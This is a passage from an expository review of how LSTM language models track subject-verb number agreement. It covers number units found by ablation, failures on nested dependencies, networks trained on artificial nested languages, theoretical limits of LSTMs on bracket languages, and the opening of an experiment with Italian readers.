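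Plural subjects can be easier for the English network even though its default is singular. Jumelet and colleagues found that a plural subject contributes much more to its verb than a singular subject does. If plural attractors are also stronger than singular ones, a simple sum can produce the English pattern. The numbers are invented, and positive values favor the correct verb.

| Contribution | SP | PS |
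|---|---|---|
| Subject | +1.0 | +3.0 |
| Attractor | −1.5 | −0.5 |
| LSTM constants | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Output constants | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Total | +0.5 | +1.5 |

PS has the larger margin even though the LSTM constants work against it. Suppose instead that the output constants favor the singular by 0.5, which is plausible for Italian because its plural verb form is not also the infinitive. The totals become +1.5 for SP and +0.5 for PS, so SP now has the larger margin, as it does in Italian. Without the subject's contribution, the totals would be +0.5 and −2.5, and the network would still choose the right verb in SP sentences but the wrong one in PS sentences. Nobody has measured these quantities in the Italian networks, but the example shows that the same mechanism can give opposite results in the two languages.

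Further evidence for a singular default comes from *Structural Supervision Improves Few-Shot Learning and Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020), in which English models were generally more accurate on singular nouns. An LSTM had the same bias for nouns it had seen twice in training and for nouns it had seen 100 times, so more experience with a noun did not remove it. When the verb came first, the models did slightly better on plural nouns, if anything. This fits the idea that singular is the base form, in which case "are" creates a stronger expectation of a plural noun than "is" does of a singular one.

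Some English language models default to the plural rather than the singular. Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023), in *Language acquisition*, trained 48 copies of GPT-2, a transformer rather than an LSTM, on English Wikipedia text. Early in training, accuracy rose sharply for plural verbs and fell for singular ones, as would happen if the networks learned how frequent each word form was before they learned agreement. The bias later disappeared in simple sentences but persisted in questions and across relative clauses.

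### What "sparse" means if the network mainly stores the plural

Lakretz and colleagues put the plural code at less than 0.2% of the network, because removing two units out of 1,300 was enough to bring average PS accuracy down to chance. But these networks default to the singular, so a network that had lost all information about a plural subject would choose the singular verb almost every time and score close to zero. With two units removed (*k* = 2), the networks still get about half of the PS sentences right, so some plural information must remain, and it takes more removals to bring accuracy down to 0.1. Two is therefore too low an estimate of how many units carry the plural, but the code is still sparse, since even ten units would be less than 0.8% of the network.

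Ablation can hardly show how a network stores the singular. Once the number signal is gone, the network defaults to the singular verb, so accuracy stays high whether the singular was stored in one unit, in hundreds or in none. Networks with a uni-polar plural unit may have no singular unit. Number has only two values, so a single unit that is active for plural and inactive for singular is enough, provided the network treats inactivity as singular.

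The plots show unit 815 holding a distinct negative value for singular subjects all the way to the verb, yet removing the unit lowers accuracy in SP sentences by only 3 points. So a unit can represent the singular even if ablating it has little effect. A better test would be to replace the negative value with the unit's plural value. If doing this after "il ragazzo accanto alle donne" ("the boy next to the women") made the network prefer the plural verb "conoscono", the negative value would be helping to keep the verb singular.

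## Why the circuit fails on nested dependencies

In most of the test sentences so far, the network has to track only one subject at a time until its verb appears. In "the boy that the farmers near the father watch knows the guy", it has to track two at once. "Knows" agrees with "boy" (the outer dependency), while "watch", inside the relative clause, agrees with "farmers" (the inner dependency). Many linguists regard recursion, the ability to build phrases inside phrases of the same kind, as central to human language.

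Lakretz and colleagues used sentences with nested dependencies in their Italian study because the circuit suggests that a network should have more trouble with the inner verb than with the outer one, even though the inner verb is closer to its subject.

### From the circuit to a prediction

The argument has four steps:

1. Only a few units carry a subject's number past an attractor.
2. Together, these units hold one number at a time.
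3. From the outer subject to the outer verb, they hold the outer subject's number.
4. If an attractor also separates the inner subject from its verb, no unit is left to carry the inner subject's number.

Ablations support the claim that only a few units carry number over long distances. Lakretz and colleagues found two of these units in the English network in 2019, and removing two or three units from the Italian networks reduced their accuracy on plural subjects to chance.

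The units hold only one number at a time, even though the English network has one unit for singular and one for plural. While unit 988 stores the singular of "boy", unit 776 is idle, but it does not store the plural of "farmers" because unit 1150 sends both units the same remember flag, which keeps their input gates closed until the outer verb. In the earlier example with invented values, this flag held the gate of unit 776 at 0.05 for the attractor "cars". It would do the same for "farmers", because nothing in the sum for that gate distinguishes an embedded subject from an attractor. Even if "farmers" did get in, the output layer would receive a singular and a plural signal together, with no indication of which verb each belongs to.

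Four units in the Italian network have a clear effect on agreement, so some of them might be free for the inner subject. Lakretz and colleagues plotted the top three while the network read nested sentences with a long inner dependency. Unit 815 held the outer subject's number until the outer verb, which directly supports the third step. The second-ranked unit is a weaker copy of unit 815 rather than a spare for the inner subject, and the third does not clearly carry number over a distance.

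Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues became more cautious in their wording as they learned about these additional units. In *Exploring Processing of Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), an earlier version of the Italian study, they inferred that the network can track only one number at a time. In the later version, they say only that it is likely to have difficulty with more than one, because the units are few and their effect shrinks quickly down the ranking.

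### Two conditions for failure

Lakretz and colleagues predict that the circuit will fail on a sentence with two subjects and two verbs only if two conditions both hold.

The circuit fails only when two long-range dependencies are open at the same time. In "the boy near the cars says that the farmer near the fathers watches the daughters", an attractor separates each subject from its verb, but the first verb, "says", comes before the second subject, "farmer". The long-range units can therefore clear the first number before they store the second.

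Both dependencies must also be long for the circuit to fail. In "the boy that the farmer watches knows the daughters", the two dependencies are open at the same time, but "farmer" is right next to "watches". The short-range units, which track the last noun, are enough for that verb, while the long-range units carry the number of "boy". The researchers expected the short-range units to be less reliable than a long-range unit, since they have no protection against other nouns.

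Lakretz, Dehaene and King apply the same reasoning to a sentence with three subjects, "The dog that the cat that the mouse bit chased ran away". The long-range units can carry the number of "dog" to "ran", and the short-range units can link "mouse" to "bit". Neither mechanism is left to link "cat" to "chased", so the middle verb should be the hardest.

They also point out that designers of parsing programs met this problem decades ago. The HOLD register, to which they compare unit 1150, works well for one unfinished dependency, but it was unclear how to extend it to several with limited memory. A standard solution in computing is a stack, a memory that adds each new item on top of the others and removes the newest first. A network with a stack could put "farmers" on top of "boy", use it for "watch", then remove it and use "boy" for "knows". The long-range units have no second level, so if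 they opened their gates for "farmers", they would lose "boy" and the network would probably get the outer verb wrong instead.

### Four kinds of sentence

To test both conditions, Lakretz and colleagues built four sets of Italian sentences. Each sentence has two dependencies, which are either successive or nested, and the second or inner one is either short or long. The table shows all four types using words from the paper's Long-Nested example.

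| Type | Italian | English |
|---|---|---|
| Short-Successive | il figlio dice che la ragazza ama | the son says that the girl loves |
| Long-Successive | il figlio dice che la ragazza accanto ai padri ama | the son says that the girl next to the fathers loves |
| Short-Nested | il figlio che la ragazza ama evita | the son that the girl loves avoids |
| Long-Nested | il figlio che la ragazza accanto ai padri ama evita | the son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids |

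"Short" and "long" refer only to the distance between "ragazza" and "ama". In both nested types, the outer dependency between "figlio" and "evita" is long.

A program generated 4,096 sentences of each type from lists of 20 nouns, 16 verbs and 4 prepositions, plus 4 verbs such as "dire" ("to say") for the successive types. The two short types have four number conditions, and the two long types have eight because they contain a third noun. If the sentences are spread evenly, each condition has 1,024 sentences in the short types and 512 in the long ones. A three-letter code such as PSP shows whether the outer subject, the inner subject and the third noun, in that order, are singular (S) or plural (P).

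The successive sentences are a close control because, up to "ama", a Long-Successive sentence differs from a Long-Nested one only by the word "dice". The nouns are the same, in the same order and at the same distance from "ama". If the network failed on "ama" in nested sentences because they contain three nouns, or because "padri" is close to the verb, it should fail in successive sentences too.

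### How the Italian network did

The study presents the error rates as bar charts, and its text describes them mainly by comparing them with chance and with one another. For sentences in which the two subjects differ in number, the results for Gulordava's Italian network were as follows:

| Type | Second or inner verb | Outer verb |
|---|---|---|
| Short-Successive | few errors | – |
| Long-Successive | few errors | – |
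| Short-Nested | many errors, but clearly better than chance (p < 0.001) | mostly right |
| Long-Nested | worse than chance | mostly right |

The first verb of the successive types stands right after its subject and is not part of the test.

In sentences with successive dependencies, unit 815 holds the first subject's number only until the first verb, then resets and stores the second subject's number, which is consistent with this argument. In "i figli dicono che la ragazza accanto ai padri" ("the sons say that the girl next to the fathers"), its cell state should therefore be positive for the plural "figli" and, after the reset, negative for the singular "ragazza". Chien and colleagues found that the English number units have short timescales after ", and", which suggests that these units may reset in a similar way.

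Without "dicono", the sentence begins "i figli che la ragazza accanto ai padri" ("the sons that the girl next to the fathers"). The verb for "figli" hasn't appeared yet, so unit 815 still stores the plural number of "figli" when the network predicts the verb for "ragazza". In most sentences of this kind, the network assigns a higher probability to "amano" ("they love") than to the correct "ama" ("she loves").

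In both types of nested sentence, when the two subjects differed in number, the error rate rose more at the inner verb than at the outer one. In Long-Nested sentences, three words separate the inner subject from its verb and seven separate the outer subject from its verb. If errors depended on distance or on the number of nouns in between, the error rate would have risen more at the outer verb. The result is therefore strong evidence for the capacity argument, and Lakretz and colleagues derived the prediction from the circuit before they had a behavioral result to explain.

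### The same sentences in English

In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) repeated the two nested tasks in English. They focused mainly on newer models but included Gulordava's English LSTM, the network with units 776, 988 and 1150.

On Long-Nested sentences, the English LSTM matched the prediction. It performed below chance on the inner verb in two conditions, SPS and PSP, and above chance on the outer verb. On Short-Nested sentences, though, it made more errors on the outer verb than on the inner one, with an error rate above 20%. The Italian network showed the opposite pattern.

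This result is compatible with the capacity argument, because each verb in a Short-Nested sentence has its own mechanism, and either mechanism could be the weaker one. The result also shows that the English long-range units are less reliable across a relative clause than across "near the car", where the network's error rate was 8 to 13% in the incongruent conditions. This fits the earlier finding that the English network handles embedded clauses less well than the Italian one.

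Lakretz, Dehaene and King also report that the English network's error rate was 22% higher on short nested sentences like "The boy that the mother likes is smiling" than on ones like "The boy that she likes is smiling". They take this as a sign that two similar subjects interfere with each other, as they do in people. A simpler explanation may be that "she" is a very reliable cue for a singular verb, while a noun like "mother" can also be followed by many other words. The 22% figure does not separate errors on the inner verb from errors on the outer one, so we cannot use it to choose between these explanations.

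The English network made more errors when the correct verb was singular, and the Italian network made more when it was plural. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that this depends on which verb form carries the extra marking, which is the singular in English ("watches") and the plural in Italian ("amano"). The same difference appears in sentences with a single dependency.

### One sentence, word by word

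The next table traces the two kinds of number unit through the opening example, assuming that long-range units keep the outer subject's number and short-range units always switch to the most recent number. According to the earlier version of the Italian study, short-range units switch at verbs as well as nouns.

| Word read | Long-range units | Short-range units | Correct next verb |
|---|---|---|---|
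| the boy | singular | singular | |
| that the | singular | singular | |
| farmers | singular | plural | |
| near the | singular | plural | |
| father | singular | singular | watch (plural) |
| watch | singular | plural | knows (singular) |

After "father", both kinds of unit signal a singular. The long-range units still hold the number of "boy", and the short-range units have replaced the number of "farmers" with that of "father". The plural that the network needs is in neither. Suppose, as before, that the long-range units contribute 1.7 and the short-range units 1.5, with positive values favoring the plural verb:

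$$\log \frac{P(\text{watch})}{P(\text{watches})} = -1.7 - 1.5 = -3.2$$

The odds are about 25 to 1 in favor of "watches". The model would favor the wrong form here as strongly as it favors the right one after "the boy probably".

The test then feeds in the correct word, "watch", whatever the network predicted. The long-range units still signal a singular, which is now the right answer. The short-range units now signal a plural because "watch" is plural, so the total is −1.7 + 1.5 = −0.2, and the network predicts "knows" by a small margin. It can therefore get the outer verb right after getting the inner one wrong.

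Changing "father" to "fathers" makes the short-range units signal a plural at the inner verb, so the two kinds of unit conflict and the total is −0.2. On these values, the network would narrowly choose "watches", but a slightly stronger short-range signal would make it choose "watch". That verb is correct, but the network would have taken the plural from "fathers" instead of "farmers".

The same comparison works for all eight conditions:

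| Condition | Outer subject's number | Third noun's number | Expected result at the inner verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSS, PPP | right | right | correct |
| SSP, PPS | right | wrong | depends on which signal is stronger |
| SPP, PSS | wrong | right | depends on which signal is stronger |
| SPS, PSP | wrong | wrong | incorrect |

"Right" here means the noun happens to have the same number as the inner subject. The account firmly predicts failure only for SPS and PSP, the two conditions in which Lakretz and colleagues report that the English LSTM performed below chance.

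### A gap in the simple sum

The sum cannot fully explain the networks' behavior, because it gives the same total, −0.2, for "the boy near the cars" and "the boy that the farmers". In both, the long-range units hold a singular and the last noun is plural. But the correct next verb is singular after "cars" and plural after "farmers", so a fixed sum must predict the wrong form for one of them. The real networks do better than chance on both.

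Something must therefore shift the balance inside the relative clause, and the output gates of the long-range units could do this. If they were only half open at "farmers", the number of "boy" would remain in memory but contribute 0.85 instead of 1.7. The total would be −0.85 + 1.5 = +0.65, which favors the correct "watch". The gates could then open fully at the outer verb. A partly open gate would also explain why the Italian network makes many errors on the inner verb of Short-Nested sentences, since some of the outer subject's number would still reach the output.

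Half-open gates would not fix the SPS sentence, where the total is still −0.85 − 1.5 = −2.35. They should also produce errors in PPS sentences such as "the boys that the farmers near the father watch". There the outer subject's number is right and the last noun's is wrong, so the total is 0.85 − 1.5 = −0.65, and the network should choose "watches". However, the English study does not name PPS among the conditions below chance. The output gates are therefore at best part of the explanation. Some trace of the inner subject's number may survive the attractor but be too weak to outweigh the other two nouns when both have the opposite number.

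### Why the errors are systematic

In the critical sentences, the networks have information about number, but it comes from the wrong noun. A network that had lost the inner subject's number would probably either choose at random, with about 50% accuracy in every condition, or default to the singular, doing well on singular verbs and badly on plural ones. The networks' results fit neither pattern.

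The errors follow a rule, but averaging over all eight conditions would hide it. A network that always made the inner verb agree with the outer subject would be right in four of the conditions, and so would one that always made it agree with the third noun. Both would score 50% on a balanced set, just like a network that guessed.

PSP is more informative here than SPS, at least in Italian. In an SPS sentence, the outer subject, the third noun and the network's default number all favor the singular, so we can't tell which of them caused an error. In a PSP sentence, the default favors the correct, singular verb. The Italian network was still below chance on these sentences, so a false plural signal must have outweighed the default. Lakretz and colleagues restrict their main analysis to plural attractors, which for the inner verb means PSP, because people make more errors with them.

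They conclude that this signal comes from the outer subject, and that in most of these sentences the network predicts the inner verb from the outer subject's number. That is probably only part of the explanation, because the third noun is plural too. In Short-Nested sentences, which have no third noun, the outer subject's number causes many errors but not a majority. In Long-Successive sentences, where the outer subject's verb has already appeared, the third noun causes few errors. The network falls below chance only when both nouns interfere with the inner subject's number and unit 815 is not available to preserve it.

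Comparing PSP with SSP would show how much the outer subject affects errors at the inner verb, because the inner subject and the third noun are the same in both. A more direct test would be to set the output of unit 815 to zero for the one step at which the network predicts the inner verb. This would remove the outer subject's main signal but leave its number in memory for the outer verb. If Lakretz and colleagues are right, accuracy on the inner verb should then rise sharply.

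### Are these sentences just too rare?

One objection is that the network fails because it has hardly ever seen sentences with nested dependencies. Lakretz and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Fred Karlsson, which found that clauses in the middle of other clauses are fairly uncommon, and that multiple nesting is rare in writing and practically absent from speech. Lampinen (2024) cites the same study in *Can Language Models Handle Recursively Nested Grammatical Structures?* and considers nested sentences a challenging test of grammar because they are rare. A model trained on Wikipedia may never have needed to handle two long dependencies at once.

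Lakretz and colleagues largely accept this. They think the network found a good solution for the sentences it usually processes, a large proportion of which are covered by the long-range and short-range units together. Lakretz, Dehaene and King attribute the failure partly to how rare sentences with two long dependencies are in training. A circuit that can carry one number is sufficient nearly all the time, so training puts little pressure on the network to develop a second. They add that a larger network would not solve the problem, because the network is short of specialized units, not units in general.

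On this view, the network can hold only one number because nested dependencies are rare, and the circuit explains what happens when a sentence requires two. The circuit also accounts for details that rarity alone does not. If the sentences were merely unfamiliar, the network should have at least as much trouble with the outer verb, which comes after the whole unusual construction, but it usually gets that verb right. Unfamiliarity also does not explain why the inner verb goes wrong so consistently when both other nouns have the opposite number from its subject.

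The researchers also give a second reply, which is hard to reconcile with the first. The Italian study mentions that networks trained on an artificial language with deep nesting also developed a sparse mechanism, and concludes that the rarity of deep nesting in natural language does not explain the sparsity. The two replies are consistent only if a sparse mechanism can hold more than one number, so that a network trained on many nested sentences could still use very few units. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021), in *Can RNNs Learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, found a unit that held more than one number in a network trained on such an artificial language.

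## Networks trained on deeply nested artificial sentences

If the networks carry only one grammatical number over a long distance because sentences in Wikipedia rarely require two, training them on many nested sentences should raise the limit. Lakretz and colleagues tested this with an artificial language in which they could control how often one subject-verb pair lies inside another.

### The artificial language

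The language has five nouns, five verbs and five filler words. Nouns and verbs are either singular or plural, while fillers, which work a little like adjectives, have no number. A probabilistic grammar generates the sentences by applying rules at random. Its main rule offers two choices:

$$S \to NP\ VP \quad \text{with probability } 1-p_1$$

$$S \to NP\ S\ VP \quad \text{with probability } p_1$$

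Each sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase that agree in number. With probability $p_1$, another whole sentence goes between them, and that sentence can contain another in the same way. $p_2$ is the probability of adding a filler before a noun or verb, and of adding each further filler before that. Raising $p_1$ makes the nesting deeper, and raising $p_2$ lengthens the distance between a noun and its verb. Nesting depth and distance are hard to separate in ordinary text.

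Here is one sentence from the paper, with "a" for fillers, "n" for nouns and "v" for verbs:

a2 a1 **n3** (singular) a5 a3 **n1** (plural) a2 a2 **v5** (plural) a4 a1 **v** (singular) a2 a5

The digits only tell the words apart. The inner verb, v5, agrees with n1, and the last verb agrees with n3, as in "the boy that the farmers watch knows". The paper labels this sentence depth 3, but it is depth 2 by the paper's own definition because it has two dependencies.

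Each parameter was set to 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, giving nine training sets of a million words each. The team cut off the extreme 5% of depths and lengths. By the rule above, this leaves a maximum depth of 2, 3 or 5, depending on $p_1$. At $p_1 = 0.5$, nearly half the sentences contain a nested sentence, and more than a fifth have at least three levels.

Lakretz and colleagues trained six kinds of recurrent network on next-word prediction:

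| Network | How it stores information |
|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | One state, recomputed at every word, without gates |
| LSTM | A cell state that gates protect |
| GRU (gated recurrent unit) | Gates, but no separate cell state |
| Ordered-neurons LSTM | An LSTM with an update rule that favours slower changes for larger phrases |
| Stack-RNN | A simple recurrent network with an added stack |
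| Stack-LSTM | An LSTM with an added stack |

The networks were all small, with at most four layers of 32 units. The tests covered nesting depths from 1 to 10, with 1 to 32 fillers between each noun or verb and the next. Each of the 170 combinations had 1,000 sentences, and the team scored every verb in them.

### Longer sentences, but not deeper ones

All six kinds of network could handle dependencies longer than those in their training sentences, though mostly when there was only one dependency. For example, the LSTM trained with both parameters at 0.5 still did well at spacings of 32 fillers, although its training sentences had spacings of at most 16. None of the networks could systematically handle deeper nesting than they had been trained on. More nesting in training helped with deeper sentences, but accuracy was often low even within the training range. It also fell faster with distance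 when there were more dependencies.

The stack networks' results are the most surprising, because a stack treats the sixth level exactly like the fifth, so a network that had learned to use one properly should handle deeper nesting easily. The stack-LSTM was almost perfect at nearly all depths and distances within its training range, and it coped with longer sentences up to depth 3, but like the other networks it failed to generalize to greater depths. Stack networks can also be hard to train. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), the best of ten stack-LSTMs did about as well as the best of ten stack-RNNs on a set of formal tasks, but the average stack-LSTM did worse.

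When each verb was scored separately, the LSTMs usually got the innermost verb or innermost few right with two fillers between words, even in sentences much deeper than their training sentences. The LSTM trained with both parameters at 0.5 was also good at the outermost verb beyond depth 5, but poor at the verbs in the middle. A network trained with both parameters at 0.7 showed the same pattern, as did the ordered-neurons LSTM and both stack networks.

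Lakretz and colleagues link success on innermost verbs to short-range units and success on outermost verbs to long-range units. The English circuit had implied the same weakness on the middle verb, "chased", in "The dog that the cat that the mouse bit chased ran away", and people have trouble with that verb too.

The success on outermost verbs may have a simpler explanation. Every sentence in this language is a single nest, so the last verb always agrees with the first noun. A network could store that noun's number, count the verbs still to come, and use the stored number when only one is left. This would work at any depth, even if the network remembered nothing about the other nouns. The LSTM's cell states do contain something like a counter, which appears as the main direction of variation in a principal component analysis.

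### Unit 23

Lakretz and colleagues ablated the units of the LSTM trained with both parameters at 0.5, one at a time, to find out how it tracked several grammatical numbers. The table lists every unit whose removal brought accuracy below 55% for verbs that should be singular (S) or plural (P). Verb 1 is the innermost.

| Depth | Verb 1 | Verb 2 | Verb 3 | Verb 4 | Verb 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
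| 1 | none | | | | |
| 2 | none | S: 23 | | | |
| 3 | none | S: 23 | S: 23 | | |
| 4 | none | none | S: 23 | S: 4, 23 | |
| 5 | none | none | S: 23; P: 12 | S: 4, 23, 26; P: 5, 6, 7 | S: 23; P: 5, 7 |

No single unit is essential for the innermost verb, which suggests that several units carry the last noun's number. For the other verbs, unit 23 matters most, at least when the correct form is singular. Accuracy on plural verbs at depths 2 to 4 also fell when the team removed the units listed for depth 5, but not below 55%. Unit 23 may seem specific to singulars partly because its output of zero is not neutral, a problem that also affects the English ablations.

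The depth 3 row matters most for the capacity argument. The middle noun at depth 3 is in the same position as "farmers" in "the boy that the farmers near the father watch knows", and the Italian network had no unit free for that second number. Here, one unit is essential for both the middle and the outer verb.

The team then plotted unit 23's output, averaged separately for each combination of singular and plural nouns. At depth 3, the curves separate just before each verb according to the number of the matching noun, starting with the innermost pair and ending with the outermost. Meanwhile, the numbers of earlier nouns remain visible as smaller differences between the curves, a pattern that Lakretz and colleagues call "fractal-like".

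An invented rule shows how one value can hold several numbers. At each noun, divide the old value $x$ by 4 and add $b$, which is +0.5 for a singular and −0.5 for a plural. At each verb, undo the last step:

$$\text{noun: } x \leftarrow \frac{x}{4} + b \qquad\qquad \text{verb: } x \leftarrow 4\,(x - b)$$

| Word read | Value of $x$ | Number of the next verb |
|---|---|---|
| first noun, singular | +0.500 | |
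| second noun, plural | −0.375 | |
| third noun, plural | −0.594 | plural |
| first verb, plural | −0.375 | plural |
| second verb, plural | +0.500 | singular |

The single value $x$ in effect acts as a stack, because its sign always gives the number of the next verb and its smaller digits store the numbers of the verbs after it.

This method requires high precision because each verb multiplies any error by 4. An error of 0.01 after the last noun grows to 0.16 by the time a depth 3 network predicts the outermost verb. At depth 4 it grows to 0.64, which is more than the 0.5 that separates the stored value from zero, so the network could predict the wrong form. An LSTM also can't do the multiplication with its forget gate, because a gate never exceeds 1. The larger value would have to come in through the candidate value, which the network computes from its previous outputs.

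Nobody has shown that unit 23 follows a rule like this. In deep sentences, the middle verbs are the hardest. If unit 23 did follow such a rule and the network relied on it alone, the outermost verb should be the hardest, because its number goes through the most multiplications. The network therefore probably has another way to keep the first noun's number, perhaps the counting shortcut.

The evidence also does not settle whether unit 23 stores all three numbers or only passes them on. Other units could store them and send the right one to unit 23 just before each verb. Removing unit 23 would do the same damage in either case. The smaller differences that persist between the curves favour storage, but the first two principal components of the whole network's output show a similar pattern, so other units may carry the same information.

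At depth 2 with 12 fillers between words, unit 23's curves for the first noun are no longer clearly separated before the outer verb, even though the training sentences included spacings of up to 16. Extensive training on nested sentences thus gave this network a way to hold several numbers, but only over fairly short distances.

This still invalidates one step in the capacity argument. Ablation can show that very few units carry number over a distance, but not that they can hold only one number. In the English network, the limit comes from the closed input gates of units 776 and 988. Keeping them closed works well when nearly every intervening noun is an attractor. In the artificial language, every intervening noun has its own verb, so a network that ignored those nouns would constantly make errors. The limit therefore depends on what training rewards as well as on the number of units.

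The result also reconciles the two replies to the rarity objection, because the network trained on constant nesting was sparse too. Its sparsity is hard to compare with that of the larger networks, though, because one unit out of 1,300 is a much smaller share than one out of a few dozen, and a network this small may have to use the same unit for several functions. A better comparison would be a network the size of the English one, trained on the artificial language.

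### What an LSTM can represent

Mathematical results can show whether an LSTM has room for nested numbers at all, whatever it learns. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, studied networks that store values with limited precision and read one symbol at a time. They showed that an LSTM unit can count without an upper limit. With the forget and input gates both at 1, the cell state changes by the candidate value at each step:

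$$C_t = C_{t-1} + \tilde{C}_t, \qquad \tilde{C}_t = +1 \text{ or } -1$$

A GRU cannot do this with a single unit, because its values always stay between −1 and 1.

Weiss and colleagues also trained both kinds of network to recognize strings of a's followed by equally many b's, with up to 100 of each. The LSTM was correct up to 256 of each and then drifted, because its gates were not fully open and its steps up and down were not quite equal. The GRU made errors within the training range, starting at 39 of each.

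By counting, a network can track how many subjects still need a verb, but not whether each one is singular or plural. In a nested sentence, the verbs agree with the nouns in reverse order, so nouns that are singular, plural and plural are followed by verbs that are plural, plural and singular. Weiss and colleagues note that machines with only a fixed set of counters cannot recognize mirror-image strings of arbitrary length. For nested agreement, an LSTM needs a mechanism beyond counting, such as a stack.

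*RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues, 2020) shows how to build a stack from an LSTM's ordinary gates. The paper uses strings of nested brackets, such as "( [ ] )", in which each closing bracket must match the last one still open. If singular nouns and verbs are round brackets and plural ones are square brackets, the artificial language is a bracket language with filler words.

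Their construction divides the units into slots, one for each level of nesting. An opening bracket opens the input gates of the first empty slot only, while the forget gates keep everything else. A closing bracket sets the forget gates of the last full slot to 0. The output gates show the rest of the network only the last full slot. Applied to "the boy that the farmers watch knows", it works like this:

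| Word read | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Visible to the output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| boy | singular | empty | singular |
| farmers | singular | plural | plural |
| watch | singular | empty | singular |
| knows | empty | empty | nothing |

The English network lacks this arrangement. Its long-range units all obey the same remember flag, whereas the stack needs separate control of each slot.

For $k$ kinds of bracket and a maximum depth of $m$, Hewitt and colleagues prove that an LSTM needs no more than

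$$3m\lceil \log_2 k \rceil - m$$

units. With two kinds of bracket, this is $2m$, so depth 3 takes 6 units and depth 10 takes 20. The 32-unit layers in the artificial-language study had room for that, and so did the 650-unit layers of the English network. Real English adds the problem of recognizing which nouns are subjects, but storing the numbers takes very little memory.

They also prove a lower limit. Before the first closing bracket at full depth, the network has to tell apart $k^m$ possible sequences. A network with $d$ units of $p$ bits each has $2^{dp}$ possible states, so

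$$2^{dp} \ge k^m, \qquad \text{or} \qquad d \ge \frac{m \log_2 k}{p}$$

For singular and plural at depth 3, there are eight possible sequences. A single unit with eight distinguishable values can represent them all, so the mathematics doesn't rule out a unit like 23. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) proves that state-space models, a newer family of recurrent networks, can handle nesting of limited depth by counting instead of using a stack, with memory that grows at the same rate.

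### What training finds

Because a proof that suitable weights exist does not mean that training will find them, Hewitt and colleagues trained LSTMs of exactly the size their formula gives on strings with up to 128 kinds of bracket and a maximum depth of 3 or 5. After training on 20 million symbols, the networks had an error below 0.0001, even on strings up to twice as long as any in training. With 128 kinds of bracket, only 31% of the combinations of open brackets in the test had occurred in training, so the networks had not simply memorized them.

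This result looks much better than those on the artificial language, but Hewitt and colleagues never tested nesting deeper than in training. They also used 20 times as much text and made the training strings long enough to return to an empty stack several times, to keep the networks from closing the last bracket simply by remembering the first. The artificial language always allows that shortcut.

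Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages*, varied length and depth separately. They trained LSTMs on strings of up to 50 brackets of two kinds, and counted a string as correct only if every prediction the LSTM made on it was correct. The table gives the percentage of correct strings.

| Length of test strings | Depth not limited | Depth at most 10 |
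|---|---|---|
| 2–50 | 99.5 | 99.9 |
| 52–100 | 75.1 | 99.6 |
| 102–150 | – | 96.0 |

Much of the apparent difficulty with long strings therefore came from their depth. When Bhattamishra and colleagues trained networks on strings up to depth 15 and tested them on deeper strings of the same length, accuracy fell gradually. Classifiers could also identify the open brackets from the LSTM's output, but the researchers had trained the classifiers together with the network, which may have led it to store the brackets in a readable form.

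Two earlier studies reached more pessimistic conclusions. Sennhauser and Berwick (2018), in *Evaluating the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Context-Free Grammars*, trained LSTMs with 2 to 50 units and measured how deep a string could be before the error rate passed 5%. The number of units needed grew exponentially with depth, whereas in Hewitt's construction it grows in proportion to depth. They also trained a network only on odd depths. Its error rate was on average 5.9 times higher on the even depths in between, which would be unexpected if the network had learned the general rule.

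In *Can Recurrent Neural Networks Learn Nested Recursion?*, Bernardy (2018) trained networks on strings of at most 10 brackets, then tested them on such strings with five more pairs around them. Standard networks did clearly better than chance on these deeper strings but were far from perfect. *Synthesizing Context-free Grammars from Recurrent Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2021) reports that the LSTM had more trouble with closing brackets in the middle of a string than at the end, and that Bernardy suspected it was counting. The trouble with middle brackets resembles the weakness on middle verbs.

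Too little training may not fully explain why networks fail to learn what they can represent. In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) built an LSTM by hand that recognizes equal numbers of a's and b's, and it made no errors on strings with up to 1,500 of each. The best network they trained first failed at 73 of each. They compared nearby settings of the weights and found that the perfect network was not an optimum of the usual training objective, so a worse network could score better on it. The usual penalties on large weights did not fix this. A penalty on the length of the network's description did, but it is unsuitable for ordinary gradient-based training. They tested only this language, which needs no stack, so the result may not carry over to nesting.

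Training on deeper examples remains the most direct remedy for failures on deep nesting, but it can make networks worse at handling long expressions. *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) compares a small transformer with a neural cellular automaton, a network of cells that repeatedly update their values from those of their neighbours. Neither generalized to deeper nesting after standard training. The transformer was perfect on flat expressions 1,000 symbols long but scored 0% on "((id))", which has two levels. Training on deeper examples brought both networks to about depth 7, but they could no longer handle much longer expressions.

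## Testing the circuit's predictions on human readers

People find nested sentences hard too. If the human brain also relied on a few specialized cells to carry a subject's number over long distances, readers should make some of the same mistakes as the Italian network. Lakretz and colleagues tested this on Italian speakers in the second half of their Italian study. They made two predictions:

1. In Long-Nested sentences whose subjects differ in number, such as "the sons that the girl next to the fathers loves avoid", people make more agreement errors on the inner verb ("loves") than on the outer one ("avoid").
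2. People make more errors on the inner verb in these sentences than in Short-Nested ones, such as "the sons that the girl loves avoid", where the inner verb comes right after its subject.

The first prediction is the bolder one, because the outer subject is always further from its verb than the inner subject is.

### The experiment

Sixty-one psychology students at the University of Milano-Bicocca, all native speakers of Italian, took part for course credit. Their average age was 23. Each read 540 sentences, of which a third were acceptable, a third had one verb in the wrong number, and a third were fillers.

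A typical violation put the plural verb "accolgono" ("welcome") after the singular subject "lo studente" ("the student") inside a relative clause. Many fillers had other mistakes, so participants could not simply watch for number errors. Some had a verb in the wrong person, or a noun or an infinitive in place of a verb. Others had a noun that made no sense, as in "the pencil says that the daughter loves the mother". In half of the fillers with an abstract or inanimate noun, the noun made sense, so participants could not identify a mistake from the noun alone.

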